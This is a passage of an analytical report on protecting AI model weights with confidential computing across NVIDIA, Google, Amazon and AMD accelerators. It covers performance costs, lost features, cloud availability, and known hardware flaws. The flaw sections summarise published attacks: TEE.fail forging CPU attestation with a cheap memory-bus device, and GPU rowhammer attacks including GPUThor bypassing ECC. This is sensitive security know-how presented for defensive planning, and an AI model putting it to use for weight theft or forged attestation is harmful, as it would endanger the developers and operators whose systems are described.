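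NVIDIA also sells Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU servers with x86 hosts, and Sina reports that these now support confidential computing too. The servers don't include the Vera CPU and its TEE, so buyers need to check that the x86 CPU has a TEE of its own, as Hopper buyers did.

### How much speed protection costs

Confidential computing slows an accelerator mainly by adding delays to the secure start of each piece of work and to data transfers between the CPU and the GPU. The compute cores run at their normal speed.

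The most detailed measurements come from the manufacturer, in NVIDIA's post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Engineers ran Qwen 3.5, an openly available model with 397 billion weights, on a server with B300 GPUs. They ran it in a virtual machine on an Intel host with TDX and changed only whether confidential computing was on. They tested seven loads, from four to 256 simultaneous requests, with prompts of about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) and answers of about 1,000. The post is undated, but the test used a driver dated 28 April 2026 in its release notes, NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026).

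| Simultaneous requests | Output lost, short prompts | Output lost, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. In its table, only two of the 14 tests lost 2% or less, and the average loss was about 3.9%. Losses averaged 4.9% with short prompts and 2.8% with long ones, possibly because long prompts create larger pieces of work, which spread the extra time for each secure start over more calculation. The time between words also increased by 0.9% to 8.1%.

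NVIDIA also measured how long users waited for the first word of an answer, but left those results out of the table. That delay could matter for a chat service, especially if each request needs a lot of data from the CPU.

These losses are small for a growing company. A fleet whose capacity grows 2.3-fold a year makes up a 3.9% loss in about two and a half weeks. For a cluster of 10,000 GPUs that cannot grow, the same loss equals 390 GPUs, or about $12 million of hardware at $30,000 each. An operator that sells every hour of its computing time would notice the loss, but most companies whose best model is at stake should be able to accept it.

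The test probably shows a favourable case. NVIDIA had helped adapt the inference software, SGLang, to protected mode, partly by keeping data transfers from delaying more urgent work. A company with its own inference software would have to do similar tuning. Both halves of the test ran in a virtual machine, so the figures leave out any performance lost by moving from bare metal to a virtual machine. The test measured inference on one server, so its results cannot be applied to training across thousands of GPUs.

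Hopper's slowdown is harder to estimate. NVIDIA left its NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve speed, which suggests that full encryption would have been too slow for ordinary use. The slowdown also depended heavily on software. According to the R580 notes, one version of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, slowed applications in Protected PCIe by up to 10%. A newer version fixed the problem on the same chips.

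### Functions that stop working

Lost functions may deter many operators more than lost speed does. The R580 release notes list several pages of features that fail or behave differently in protected mode, and separate those that are incompatible with confidential computing from those that NVIDIA might support in a future release.

GPUDirect RDMA, in the incompatible group, is probably the most important loss. It lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly when GPUs in different servers exchange data. In protected mode, this data has to pass through the CPU's memory. Training depends heavily on fast exchange between servers, so an operator would have good reason to leave protection off during a large run.

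TEE-I/O could in principle restore direct access, because it lets the virtual machine trust other devices as well as the GPU. The network card and the host would have to support it. NVIDIA does not promise this in the R580 notes, which cover systems with bounce buffers.

Other losses affect the engineers who build and tune programs:

- Programs cannot reserve host memory in the usual way for fast transfers to the GPU. One of NVIDIA's own libraries, for common image and signal calculations, may fail for this reason.
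- Several programs cannot share a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, though NVIDIA might enable this later.
- In Protected PCIe, only NVIDIA's own communication library works between GPUs, and programs cannot share GPU memory with each other through the usual function.
- Besides the chip's performance counters, engineers lose NVIDIA's Nsight tuning tools, which firewalls block, according to NVIDIA's operations guide.

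Software that an operator wrote before buying protected chips may need changes to run on them. A developer serving one model on standard software might need almost none, but one with a lot of old code would have to change each program that handles valuable weights. NVIDIA says most code runs unchanged, and a standard inference program worked well in its B300 test.

Operators also have to keep firmware updated, meet NVIDIA's licensing requirements and use the same protection setting for all the GPUs in a server. Hopper needed firmware version 1.8.0 for the R580 release, while Protected PCIe had needed only 1.7.0 when it came out. An older version, 1.6.0, made it more likely that a GPU or switch would disappear from the bus after a power cycle. Operators of large fleets have to schedule and test these updates, though none requires new hardware.

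### Which clouds offer it

Companies that rent accelerators need their cloud provider to do most of this work first. According to Sina's October 2026 report, Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing. Google Cloud is extending it to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 racks. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, plans to build the bare-metal mode into Model Vault, its service for running models in dedicated environments. Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo will offer the feature in certified systems for companies that run their own servers.

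The list may be incomplete, so Amazon could offer such a service despite not appearing on it. The list also omits the GPU models and regions that each provider covers. A provider could support confidential computing on a few H100 servers and run most of its Blackwell capacity without it.

Customers can now choose between three forms of confidential computing. Confidential virtual machines suit clouds that divide their servers with a hypervisor. Confidential containers package a program with the files it needs and run it inside a protected virtual machine under Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their servers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers list H100 and H200 systems among those in the first general release. Confidential Bare Metal suits customers who rent whole servers, as the developers of leading models often do.

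A developer that rents its accelerators, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, does not control the host. It can ask for a protected mode when it negotiates a contract, but the provider chooses the CPUs and often has to buy them before the customer arrives. A developer that signs for x86 Blackwell servers should ask which CPU generation they use, and one that signs for GB200 racks should ask whether the October 2026 support covers them.

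## What Google, Amazon and AMD accelerators offer

A developer that rents NVIDIA chips can use a protected mode only if both NVIDIA and the cloud provider support it. Google and Amazon are both the chip designer and the cloud provider when they rent out their own accelerators. AMD sells its Instinct GPUs to server makers and cloud providers, as NVIDIA does with its GPUs, and also makes CPUs with a TEE.

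All three companies seem to publish less about accelerator security than NVIDIA does. In the table, "not stated" means the company does not appear to have described the feature for that generation, though the chip may have it.

| Accelerator | Root of trust | Attestation a customer can check | Isolation from the host or its staff | Encrypted accelerator links or memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs before Trillium | Titan chip in the server | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
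| Trillium and later TPUs | Titan chip in the server | Google checks it internally; outside inspection promised | Locked-down servers without administrator logins | Not stated |
| Trainium1 | Nitro hardware in the server | Not on Amazon's support list | From Amazon's staff, through Nitro | Not stated |
| Trainium2 | Nitro hardware in the server | Yes, for the server's software | From Amazon's staff, through Nitro | Secure links promised in 2024; memory not stated |
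| Trainium3 | Nitro hardware in the server | Not on Amazon's support list | From Amazon's staff, through Nitro | Not stated |
| AMD MI350X, MI355X | Firmware checks | Not stated | Between customers sharing a GPU | GPU communication; memory not stated |
| AMD MI350P | Secure boot, identity key | Yes, according to AMD | Yes, with AMD EPYC 9005 CPUs | GPU communication; memory not stated |
| AMD MI400 series | Secure boot | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch | Links between GPUs; memory not stated |

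### Google's TPUs and Private AI Compute

Google's servers contain a security chip called Titan, which sits between the memory that stores the start-up code and the parts that run it. Titan checks signatures and rejects withdrawn code, and a machine that fails the check cannot join Google's production systems. Google also uses Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers build into processors. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists TPUs among the chips whose firmware Caliptra can check, but does not specify which generations. It discusses confidential computing only for CPUs and GPUs.

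A year later, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) reported that the company had extended the Titanium security design to TPU hardware, starting with Trillium, the sixth generation, to meet the needs of a new service. Trillium is the v6e in the delivery figures above, so the roughly 2.4 million v5e chips that Google had received by October 2025 belong to the generation before the change.

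Google's Private AI Compute service answers requests from Pixel phones that need a larger model than the phone can run. The phone encrypts the request and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address. A front-end server in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU receives the request. The request then goes to another confidential virtual machine, which chooses a TPU server to run the model. Before two servers exchange data, each checks the other's credentials, which Google issues only if a server's attestation matches internal reference values. The system discards the user's data when the session ends.

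The TPU servers use what Google calls a hardened platform, with security "comparable to a typical TEE". Google appears to verify the host's system software from the start of the boot process and then remove every way for staff to log in, even in an emergency, whereas a confidential virtual machine would keep that software out. Google's approach should stop an insider with administrator rights, but a flaw in the server's approved software could expose more than it would in a confidential virtual machine.

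Google also mentions memory encryption but does not specify whether it covers the TPU's own high-bandwidth memory, or whether the links between TPUs carry encrypted data. Encrypted links would fit Google's stated principle of distrusting every cable and connector outside a chip's package. These links matter more as clusters grow, and Ironwood, the generation after Trillium, runs in clusters of up to 9,216 chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google details cloud-based Private AI Compute system for securing Pixel data* (2025).

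Google built the service to protect users' data. The same barriers should keep an administrator from copying Gemini's weights off these servers, but they don't protect copies of the model on ordinary TPU servers.

### What outsiders can check

Google hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to examine the system in 2025. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes the review, which took ten consultants 100 person-days. They spent 21 person-days reviewing the system's architecture, including the TPU platform. They then examined software around the TPUs in detail, including the encryption library and the front-end server, but not the AMD-based platform. For one check, Google shared a screen to show them that crashing programs did not save their memory to a file. The most notable flaws they found were rated low risk or were unlikely to be exploited.

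Anderson and colleagues conclude that users have strong protection from malicious insiders, but not from Google acting as an organisation. Google could, for example, make its central scheduler issue credentials to a modified server that copies users' data. A company that designs the hardware could also give the chip a hidden channel for extracting data. Computing on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the company, but it is far too slow for modern AI models.

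A phone can confirm that its server controls a key that Google gives only to approved servers. Google also publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the servers' programs in a public ledger before running them. Outsiders can therefore see when a program changes, but not the hardware evidence that ties a listed program to a particular server. Google said that a future release would let experts inspect this evidence.

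The missing evidence matters little when Google protects its own weights, because Google only has to convince itself, but it matters far more to an AI developer that rents TPUs and wants protection from Google's staff. Google does not appear to offer these customers a way to check the TPU and its server before they release a decryption key.

### Amazon's Nitro cards

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, puts most of its protection outside the accelerator. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes the three parts of its Nitro system, launched in 2017. Nitro cards handle storage and networking on hardware physically separate from the host's CPU. A security chip protects the firmware from unauthorised changes. A small hypervisor divides the server between customers and offers no way to log in.

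One of the cards, the Nitro Controller, is the root of trust for the whole server and manages the other components' firmware, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. Amazon staff can send commands to a server only through authenticated, logged interfaces that cannot reach customers' data. Amazon has written this restriction into its service terms, and NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023.

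This barrier does not depend on the accelerator. AWS applies it to servers with Trainium chips, Inferentia inference chips or NVIDIA GPUs, including the P4 servers that use the A100. A customer who rents an A100 from Amazon therefore gets some protection from the cloud provider's staff, even though the chip does not support confidential computing.

When Amazon introduced attestation for its servers in September 2025, it acknowledged that customers could already configure a server to lock out their own administrators but had no way to verify that a particular server had that configuration (AWS, 2025). A customer now builds a machine image, a file containing the operating system and programs, and records its fingerprint. As the server starts, a virtual security module called NitroTPM measures what loads. Amazon's key service can then release the key to the weights only if the measurement matches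 the fingerprint, which protects the weights from the developer's own staff as well as from outsiders.

Amazon added this without changing the accelerators. In April 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed Inf1 servers, which use the first Inferentia chip, from 2019. It also listed Trainium2 servers but not Trainium1 or Trainium3, so a newer accelerator does not guarantee earlier support. AWS's July 2026 list for its European cloud includes GB200 servers, so customers could verify the software on at least some Grace Blackwell machines, whose CPUs have no TEE.

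Amazon's report covers the software on the server, whereas NVIDIA's attestation gives evidence about the GPU itself and is signed by a company other than the cloud provider. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, Amazon's measurements include the code that loads the operating system and the rules for secure boot. Some entries for earlier boot code always hold the same value so that Amazon can update that code, and the measurements do not appear to include the accelerator's firmware. The customer has to trust Amazon for the earlier boot code and the firmware.

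Amazon can also improve Nitro through its hypervisor. In 2026 it introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart, along with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that the code does this correctly. Wilson's account of the proof covers the isolation code but not the accelerator's circuits or an attacker who records signals inside the server.

New cards and software cannot encrypt a link whose chips lack the necessary circuits. In 2024 AWS said it planned an end-to-end encrypted flow for Trainium2 and Blackwell servers, and that both chips offered secure communication between devices. It does not appear to have published how Trainium2 encrypts its links, or whether every customer's traffic uses the feature. AWS advertises that Trainium3's links join up to 144 chips at 2 terabytes a second per chip, but makes no comparable claim about encryption. On servers with recent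 CPUs, AWS encrypts the host's memory, but it does not promise the same for the accelerators' memory.

Amazon's Nitro cards therefore help most against remote intruders and insiders, and least against a state that can open the server. The cards also become outdated. Amazon has produced several versions of the Nitro hardware, and a feature that needs new circuits in the card would require new cards. But Amazon can put a new card in its next server of any type, including one with purchased GPUs, without waiting for the next Trainium chip.

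### AMD's CPUs and GPUs

AMD's SEV-SNP already provides the host side of confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, but AMD has taken longer to offer confidential computing that combines SEV-SNP with its own GPUs.

AMD attaches other devices through SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO), its host-side support for the TDISP standard, which Blackwell also supports. AMD says the device itself must keep the virtual machine's data away from any controls the host can operate. Updating the CPU therefore does not make SEV-TIO work with a GPU that lacks this isolation.

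AMD published the interface after it started shipping the GPUs. *SEV TIO* (Kardashevskiy, 2024) showed that AMD's engineers were still coordinating the necessary changes to Linux. AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) was still a technical preview in July 2025. AMD had started shipping its MI350 series two months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*. Buyers of the first MI350 GPUs therefore faced a wait like the one H100 buyers had.

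The MI350P is the only Instinct model that AMD clearly pairs with its CPU isolation. In a May product brief, AMD (2026) recommends using this plug-in card with EPYC 9005 CPUs for confidential computing. The card checks its firmware at start-up and has an identity based on the DICE standard. Under DICE, each boot stage derives a new key from the previous stage's secret and a fingerprint of the code it is about to run. Changed firmware produces a different key, so someone checking the card can detect the change.

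In this marketing brief, AMD notes that some features depend on other companies to activate them or vary between operating systems. The brief gives no performance figures for protected mode and does not specify how many cards one confidential virtual machine can use. One MI350P has 144 GB of memory, far too little for the largest models, so developers of those models would need to know whether several cards can work together in protected mode.

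AMD claims less for the MI350X and MI355X, the versions it sells in eight-GPU servers. It advertises trusted firmware, secure sharing between customers and encrypted GPU communication on its product page, but makes no explicit claim about confidential virtual machines. AMD describes the speed and layout of the links between GPUs in its architecture paper for the series, but doesn't explain how it encrypts them. An explanation would help buyers judge whether the encryption covers all traffic and how much it slows training.

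AMD's MI400 series, launched this year, has secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs (AMD, 2026). AMD does not mention attestation or memory encryption in the launch announcement. A buyer should probably not assume that the MI455X, the newer and faster GPU that AMD recommends for training the most advanced AI models, has every feature of the MI350P.

### Designing a chip or waiting for one

A company that designs its own accelerators can decide to add a security feature without persuading a supplier. Suppose two companies realise in January 2027 that they need a new security circuit. One designs its own chips and the other buys them from a vendor. The in-house team and the vendor both freeze a design every July and deliver it in volume 18 months later. The first company adds the circuit before the July 2027 freeze and receives the chips in January 2029. The second spends a year convincing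 its vendor, so the circuit has to wait for the July 2028 freeze and the chips arrive in January 2030.

If both fleets grow 2.3-fold a year, the feature then takes about ten months to reach half of each fleet's capacity. The designer reaches that point in November 2029, after waiting almost three years, and the buyer reaches it a year later.

A company that buys its accelerators could also get security features sooner than one that designs its own, because a vendor with many customers may have started work earlier at another customer's request. NVIDIA delivered GPUs with confidential-computing circuits from October 2022, while Google dates its TPU protections to Trillium, which reached cloud customers about two years later. NVIDIA's eight-GPU protected mode for Hopper was available by about April 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute that November. Google may have used hardened TPUs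 internally before then, so the service's launch is only a rough guide to when the protections were first used, but these dates give no sign that designing the chip made Google faster.

Companies that design their own accelerators have an advantage in fitting the parts together. Google chose the CPU, security chip and TPU for its protected service and wrote the software that connects them. Buyers can end up with mismatched parts, as NVIDIA's customers did when Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing came attached to Grace CPUs without a TEE. But NVIDIA designed both chips, so having a single designer does not guarantee that the parts match.

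An in-house team may also face less outside pressure to add security features. Banks, hospitals and governments that buy commercial GPUs can demand proof that satisfies their auditors. A company designing chips mainly for itself has little reason to let outsiders check them, and may prefer that its engineers work on speed. Egan also notes that chip vendors and cloud providers are developing the protection protocols for AI work with little input from other security researchers, so outsiders don't have much influence over the next design of either kind of chip.

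AI developers that rent Trainium chips or TPUs are in the same position as chip buyers but have fewer alternatives. Several clouds rent NVIDIA GPUs, so a customer can move to one that supports a protected mode, although moving takes time. A developer that has tuned its software for one company's accelerators may have to rewrite much of it to switch to another's. A very large tenant may be able to negotiate for a feature in the next design if it asks before that design is frozen.

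Neither approach changes the accelerators already in service. Amazon's Nitro cards may shorten the delay in adopting security features more than its accelerator designs do, because Amazon can use the cards to add some protections to servers it already owns. Most buyers have no equivalent of Nitro, which Amazon has been building on since 2017.

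## Flaws found in chips already installed

Researchers keep testing chips for years after manufacturers sell them, and some of the flaws they find are in circuits that no update can change. If they find such a flaw two years into a chip's five-year life, the chip will have it for the remaining three years.

The flaw stays in the fleet for longer than that because the manufacturer has no corrected chip to sell when the flaw is published. Suppose a chip went on sale in January 2025 and researchers publish a flaw in its circuits in January 2027. The manufacturer corrects the design before its next freeze in July 2027 and delivers the new chip 18 months later, in January 2029. Customers who need capacity in the meantime keep buying the flawed chip, and the last of those retires in January 2034, seven years after the flaw became public. Fast growth spreads new features quickly, but it also adds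 flawed chips until the corrected ones arrive. In a fleet that grows 2.3-fold a year, chips bought after publication would supply about 82% of capacity by then.

Most flaws are easier to repair than this one. The table sorts them by what the operator has to do.

| Repair | What it costs the operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Update to a driver, firmware or other software | Testing and a restart of each server | Faults in the switch software of NVIDIA's GB300 racks |
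| Change of configuration | Some speed, memory or convenience for as long as the setting is on | Error correction in GPU memory |
| Replacement only | A new chip or server | The memory encryption in current server CPUs |

Updates fix more flaws than any other remedy. In August 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told operators in *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) to update several NVIDIA products, including the software that runs its network switches. The affected switch software included the version for GB300 racks, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026). Once an operator installs the new version, no part of the flaw remains in the hardware.

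An update can sometimes fix a flaw in the mechanism that checks updates. In February 2025 Google's researchers disclosed that AMD's server CPUs used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor. An attacker with administrator rights could load altered microcode and undermine SEV-SNP. AMD fixed the flaw with an update.

### Memory encryption in server CPUs

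The most serious recent finding for confidential computing on GPUs is an attack on the host's CPU. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that someone with physical access to a server can recover secrets from the TEEs of recent Intel and AMD CPUs. These CPUs encrypt the host's memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore learn something about data that should be unreadable. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, partly from second-hand parts.

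The researchers extracted the secret key that proves a CPU's identity in attestation. They took it from machines that had all of Intel's updates and that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. Anyone with that key can sign a false report for an unprotected machine. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at the highest trust level.

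This also affects NVIDIA's GPUs, although Chuang and colleagues did not break the GPU itself. The GPU's protected mode depends on a confidential virtual machine in the host. The researchers could present a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own, which let them run work without any protection and still pass the customer's checks.

A thief who has one such key does not need to go near the data centre where the model runs. If a developer releases its decryption key to any server with a valid report, the thief can set up an unprotected server elsewhere and request the weights. One second-hand CPU would be enough if the developer does not check which CPU the request comes from.

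The affected hardware includes most of the hosts that an AI company could choose. Intel's notice on *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, including both Intel generations that NVIDIA lists as supported hosts. *TEE.fail* extends the same team's earlier WireTap project, which attacked third-generation Xeons with older memory, as did another team's Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues also tested AMD's Zen 5, whose "ciphertext hiding" feature keeps encrypted memory out of the hypervisor's view but does not protect against a device attached to the memory wires.

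Neither manufacturer will repair the chips. Intel indicated to the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Programmers could change their software to expose less, but this would probably be expensive, according to The Hacker News (2025). It also reported no known use of the attack by criminals.

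In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel suggested a stricter memory setting for additional protection. Intel (2026) calls this setting cryptographic integrity mode, one of two modes of TDX. Its integrity checks detect altered data. Intel describes the TEE.fail device as passive, meaning that it only reads data, so the stricter mode may not help much against it.

### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

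Manufacturers publish a threat model for each security feature, describing the attackers it should stop. Intel and AMD leave out attackers who can attach equipment to the server, partly because stopping them would slow the protection or reduce the amount of memory it covers. An earlier Intel design for client computers encrypted memory in a way that hid repeated values, but it could protect only 512 MB. Intel switched to deterministic encryption, which does not hide them, to raise the limit to 1 TB. Cloud customers with large virtual machines need the higher limit, as do companies that load large models through the host's memory.

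Manufacturers also assume that the data-centre operator controls who enters the building. Locks and guards can protect thousands of servers at once, while an extra circuit adds to the price of every CPU, including those sold to customers who don't face powerful attackers. Relying on the operator is sensible if the customer trusts it, but many customers are drawn to confidential computing because they would rather not have to.

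*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examines the H100's protected mode. The researchers had to infer some of its workings because NVIDIA does not publish the firmware. NVIDIA's threat model includes an attacker who records traffic on the PCIe bus or replaces the GPU's firmware, but not one who opens the GPU's package and probes the connection to its memory. Gu and colleagues call that attack highly impractical.

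An attacker can attach a device to the host's memory for under $1,000, whereas opening a chip package requires a laboratory. Because the weights pass through the host's memory on their way to the GPU, an H100 server protects them from someone with physical access only as well as it resists the memory attack.

Buyers can easily miss these exclusions. In its white paper introducing TDX, Intel promises security against most software attacks and "many hardware-based attacks". A reader might reasonably have assumed these included a recording device on the memory bus. Intel bases its exclusion on a 2021 technical paper about SGX, an older TEE. The detailed limits tend to be in such papers, so buyers worried about physical attacks have to look there before ordering.

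The exclusions leave out the attacker that a company worried about states cares about most. The SL5 task force plans for opponents with budgets of up to $1 billion, but vendors of commercial TEEs don't claim to protect against an opponent with $1,000 and a few hours alone with the server. The task force demands tamper protection in future accelerators and also wants to restrict access to the rooms that house them. In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues would let only people with the highest of five clearance levels enter sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not be there alone.

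Physical security protects a CPU's keys only if it starts before an attacker can get to the CPU. A key extracted in a warehouse stays valid after the CPU reaches a guarded building. The same risk applies to second-hand servers and to servers that a cloud provider has moved from a less secure site. A company that relies on physical security therefore needs to know where its hosts have been since they left the factory.

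Customers can also restrict which machines they trust. Chuang and colleagues observed that, after the disclosure, several deployments began to check that a CPU was in a known cloud facility. A stricter version is an allow-list of individual CPUs, which rejects any other CPU, even a genuine one. This is awkward for the open networks that the researchers attacked, which let anyone join with a valid report. It should be fairly easy for an AI developer with a fixed set of servers, and it needs no new hardware. But it offers no protection if someone extracts a key from a CPU on the list.

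### Bit errors in GPU memory

A repair for a flaw in GPU memory can work when researchers publish an attack but fail a year later. *GPUHammer* (July 2025) described how a program on a GPU could cause errors in memory it had no right to change. The University of Toronto researchers demonstrated the attack on NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, but found no errors on the A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

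NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the hardware can detect and fix errors. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported that the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from Volta to Blackwell. On the A6000, ECC uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow work by up to 10%. AMD gave similar advice in December. In *GPUHammer* (2025), AMD relies on ECC for its GDDR6 products, which are all from the Radeon line, not the Instinct line.

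Later attacks were more serious. *GPUBreach* (2026) showed that errors in the GPU's page tables, which record which program may use which part of memory, could give an attacker access to all of the GPU's memory, including a model's weights. ECC still stopped this attack.

In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that can succeed even with error-correcting code (ECC) turned on. On four workstation cards of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, the attack caused up to 500 times as many errors per gigabyte as the best earlier one. ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two, but it can change a block with three wrong bits to another wrong value without reporting an error. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 cases of two wrong bits in a block and two cases of three. With ECC on, they took full control of an A6000's host computer.

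Lin and colleagues demonstrated the takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that it worked on all four cards. The other three cards were in the cloud, and the provider gave customers no option to enable ECC. Renters may therefore be unable to make a configuration change that the manufacturer recommends and the chip supports.

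According to a summary by OSG (2026), a research-computing network, NVIDIA issued new guidance that ECC is not a complete defence and that a driver update alone does not fix the problem. NVIDIA also advised operators to restrict which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, and to use data-centre products where they need more assurance. Lin and colleagues believe a lasting solution needs stronger error correction or better defences inside the memory chips. Thirteen months earlier, the repair for the A6000 had been a change of settings, but now there was only a partial defence, which could not be completed without new hardware.

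The threat to the accelerators that hold the most valuable weights is much less certain. Lin and colleagues caused no errors on any of the HBM cards they tested, but they point out that the A100 and its successors use the same class of error correction, so three wrong bits could get past it if someone found a way to produce them. Blackwell's newer repair mechanism would slow an attack without preventing it. An attacker also has to run a program on the GPU, which is easier on a shared machine than on one that a single developer rents.

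A flaw can also end a chip's service life early. When an Ampere GPU detects errors it cannot correct, it retires the affected part of its memory and uses a spare. The researchers could use up the spares in one region of an A6000's memory within 18 hours, after which the card reported itself as defective.

### Restoring trust after an update

Repairing the hardware protects a remote customer who relies on attestation only if the customer also stops trusting the unrepaired version. Otherwise an insider could reinstall the old firmware, whose signature is still valid, and bring back the flaw.

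To fix a flaw through firmware, the manufacturer publishes new firmware and the fingerprints that a healthy chip should report. Operators install the firmware and restart their servers. The verifier, the service that checks attestation reports before releasing a key, then stops accepting the old fingerprints. On chips that can reject withdrawn versions, the operator can also permanently block the old firmware from starting.

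The timing of the verifier's change matters because updating a fleet can take days. Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers, can spare 2% at a time, and needs two hours to empty, update and reload each one. The update takes 100 hours, a little over four days. If the verifier rejects the old version from the first day, most of the fleet cannot obtain the weights after a restart. If it accepts the old version until the last server is ready, an attacker has four days to exploit the flaw. A developer that rents from several clouds has to wait for the slowest one to finish updating or stop using its servers.

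A strict verifier can also reject secure chips. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements the chip reports. In an advisory about certain drivers, NVIDIA warned that these GPUs could fail attestation even though they had no security problem. An operator that sees many false alarms may be tempted to loosen the checks, which would also make them accept firmware with real flaws.

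A leaked identity key is harder to deal with than flawed firmware. With the DICE scheme on AMD's MI350P, a firmware update produces a new key, and the verifier can refuse the old one. If the chip's permanent secret leaks, no update can replace it. The manufacturer can only revoke the chip's certificate, after which the chip can still do ordinary work but can never pass attestation again.

Revocation also depends on someone noticing the theft. Intel's system showed no problem with the CPUs in the TEE.fail experiments, and a careful thief would give Intel no reason to revoke anything. Manufacturers could revoke every CPU with the weakness, but Intel and AMD consider the attack out of scope, so customers who want to refuse those CPUs have to write their own rule.

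Ordinary security software may not help either, because companies track known flaws largely by their numbers in the public CVE catalogue. OSG noted that GPUThor had no CVE number, and according to the forum post mentioned above, neither did TEE.fail. A company's records could therefore show every server as fully patched when some have flaws that no patch addresses.

### Distrusting a whole generation

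If a flaw cannot be repaired, a company can stop using the affected chip generation for its most valuable models. The cost depends on how much of its fleet that generation makes up and whether anyone sells a replacement without the flaw.

Epoch AI estimates that Hopper made up 39% of the capacity NVIDIA delivered outside China from 2022 to October 2025, and Blackwell 58%. A company with the same mix that stopped trusting Hopper in October 2025 would have lost about 39% of its capacity for sensitive work. If its fleet kept growing 2.3-fold a year and all the new chips were sound, it would have recovered the loss in about five months.

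Distrusting Blackwell would have been far worse, leaving the company with only 42% of its capacity and no newer NVIDIA generation to buy until Rubin shipped in the second half of 2026. A flaw in the current generation therefore hurts a fast-growing company more than a flaw in an older generation does, even though the newer chips have more security features.

A flaw can also affect more than one generation of chips if the manufacturer reuses a circuit. If Hopper and Blackwell shared an unrepairable flaw, 97% of the capacity in the example would be affected, and the company would almost certainly keep using it. TEE.fail is close to this case, because the researchers believe it affects nearly all commercially available server TEEs. Operators that refused all the affected hosts would have few others to buy, so most will probably accept weaker security guarantees from their CPUs and tighten physical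 security at their buildings.

### Firmware signatures and quantum computers

Chips in service today have another weakness that nobody can exploit yet. Most firmware signatures rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Someone with such a computer could work out the manufacturer's private signing key from the public one and sign malicious firmware that every chip of that model would accept. Cryptographers have designed signatures that should resist this attack, but a chip must be able to check them.

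If an accelerator's permanent boot code can verify only older signatures, the manufacturer can still issue firmware that applies a newer check to everything that starts later. But an attacker who uses a quantum computer to forge the signature on the first piece of updatable firmware could leave the newer check out. Attestation might reveal the change, unless the chip also signs its reports with an older method whose signatures the attacker can forge.

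Service life matters more for firmware signatures than for encryption. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it in 15 years, but a forged firmware signature is useful only while the chip is running. An accelerator retired in 2031 is safe from this attack if the first suitable quantum computer appears in 2035. Nobody knows when such a computer will appear, so governments have set dates by which systems should be ready.

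In 2022 the US National Security Agency issued a timetable for moving national security systems, which include classified government networks, to quantum-resistant cryptography. Software and firmware signing comes first. Under the timetable, suppliers were to prefer quantum-resistant signatures by 2025, and the systems are to use them exclusively by 2030. A chip that enters service at the end of 2026 without support for these signatures would have about two years of a six-year life left at the 2030 deadline, and would then need an exception or early retirement.

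The timetable does not apply to an AI company that serves ordinary customers. It would matter for the dedicated government facilities that Nevo and RAND propose, and for any cloud provider that wants to move accelerators from commercial to classified work. Such a provider would have to consider the 2030 date when it buys the chips, even if it has no government customer for them yet.

The Open Compute Project's specification of January 2026 also requires quantum-resistant firmware signatures. If delivery follows design freeze by 18 months, as assumed above, the design of any accelerator that reaches customers before July 2027 was frozen before the specification appeared. Some manufacturers may have included the feature anyway, since the change was long expected.

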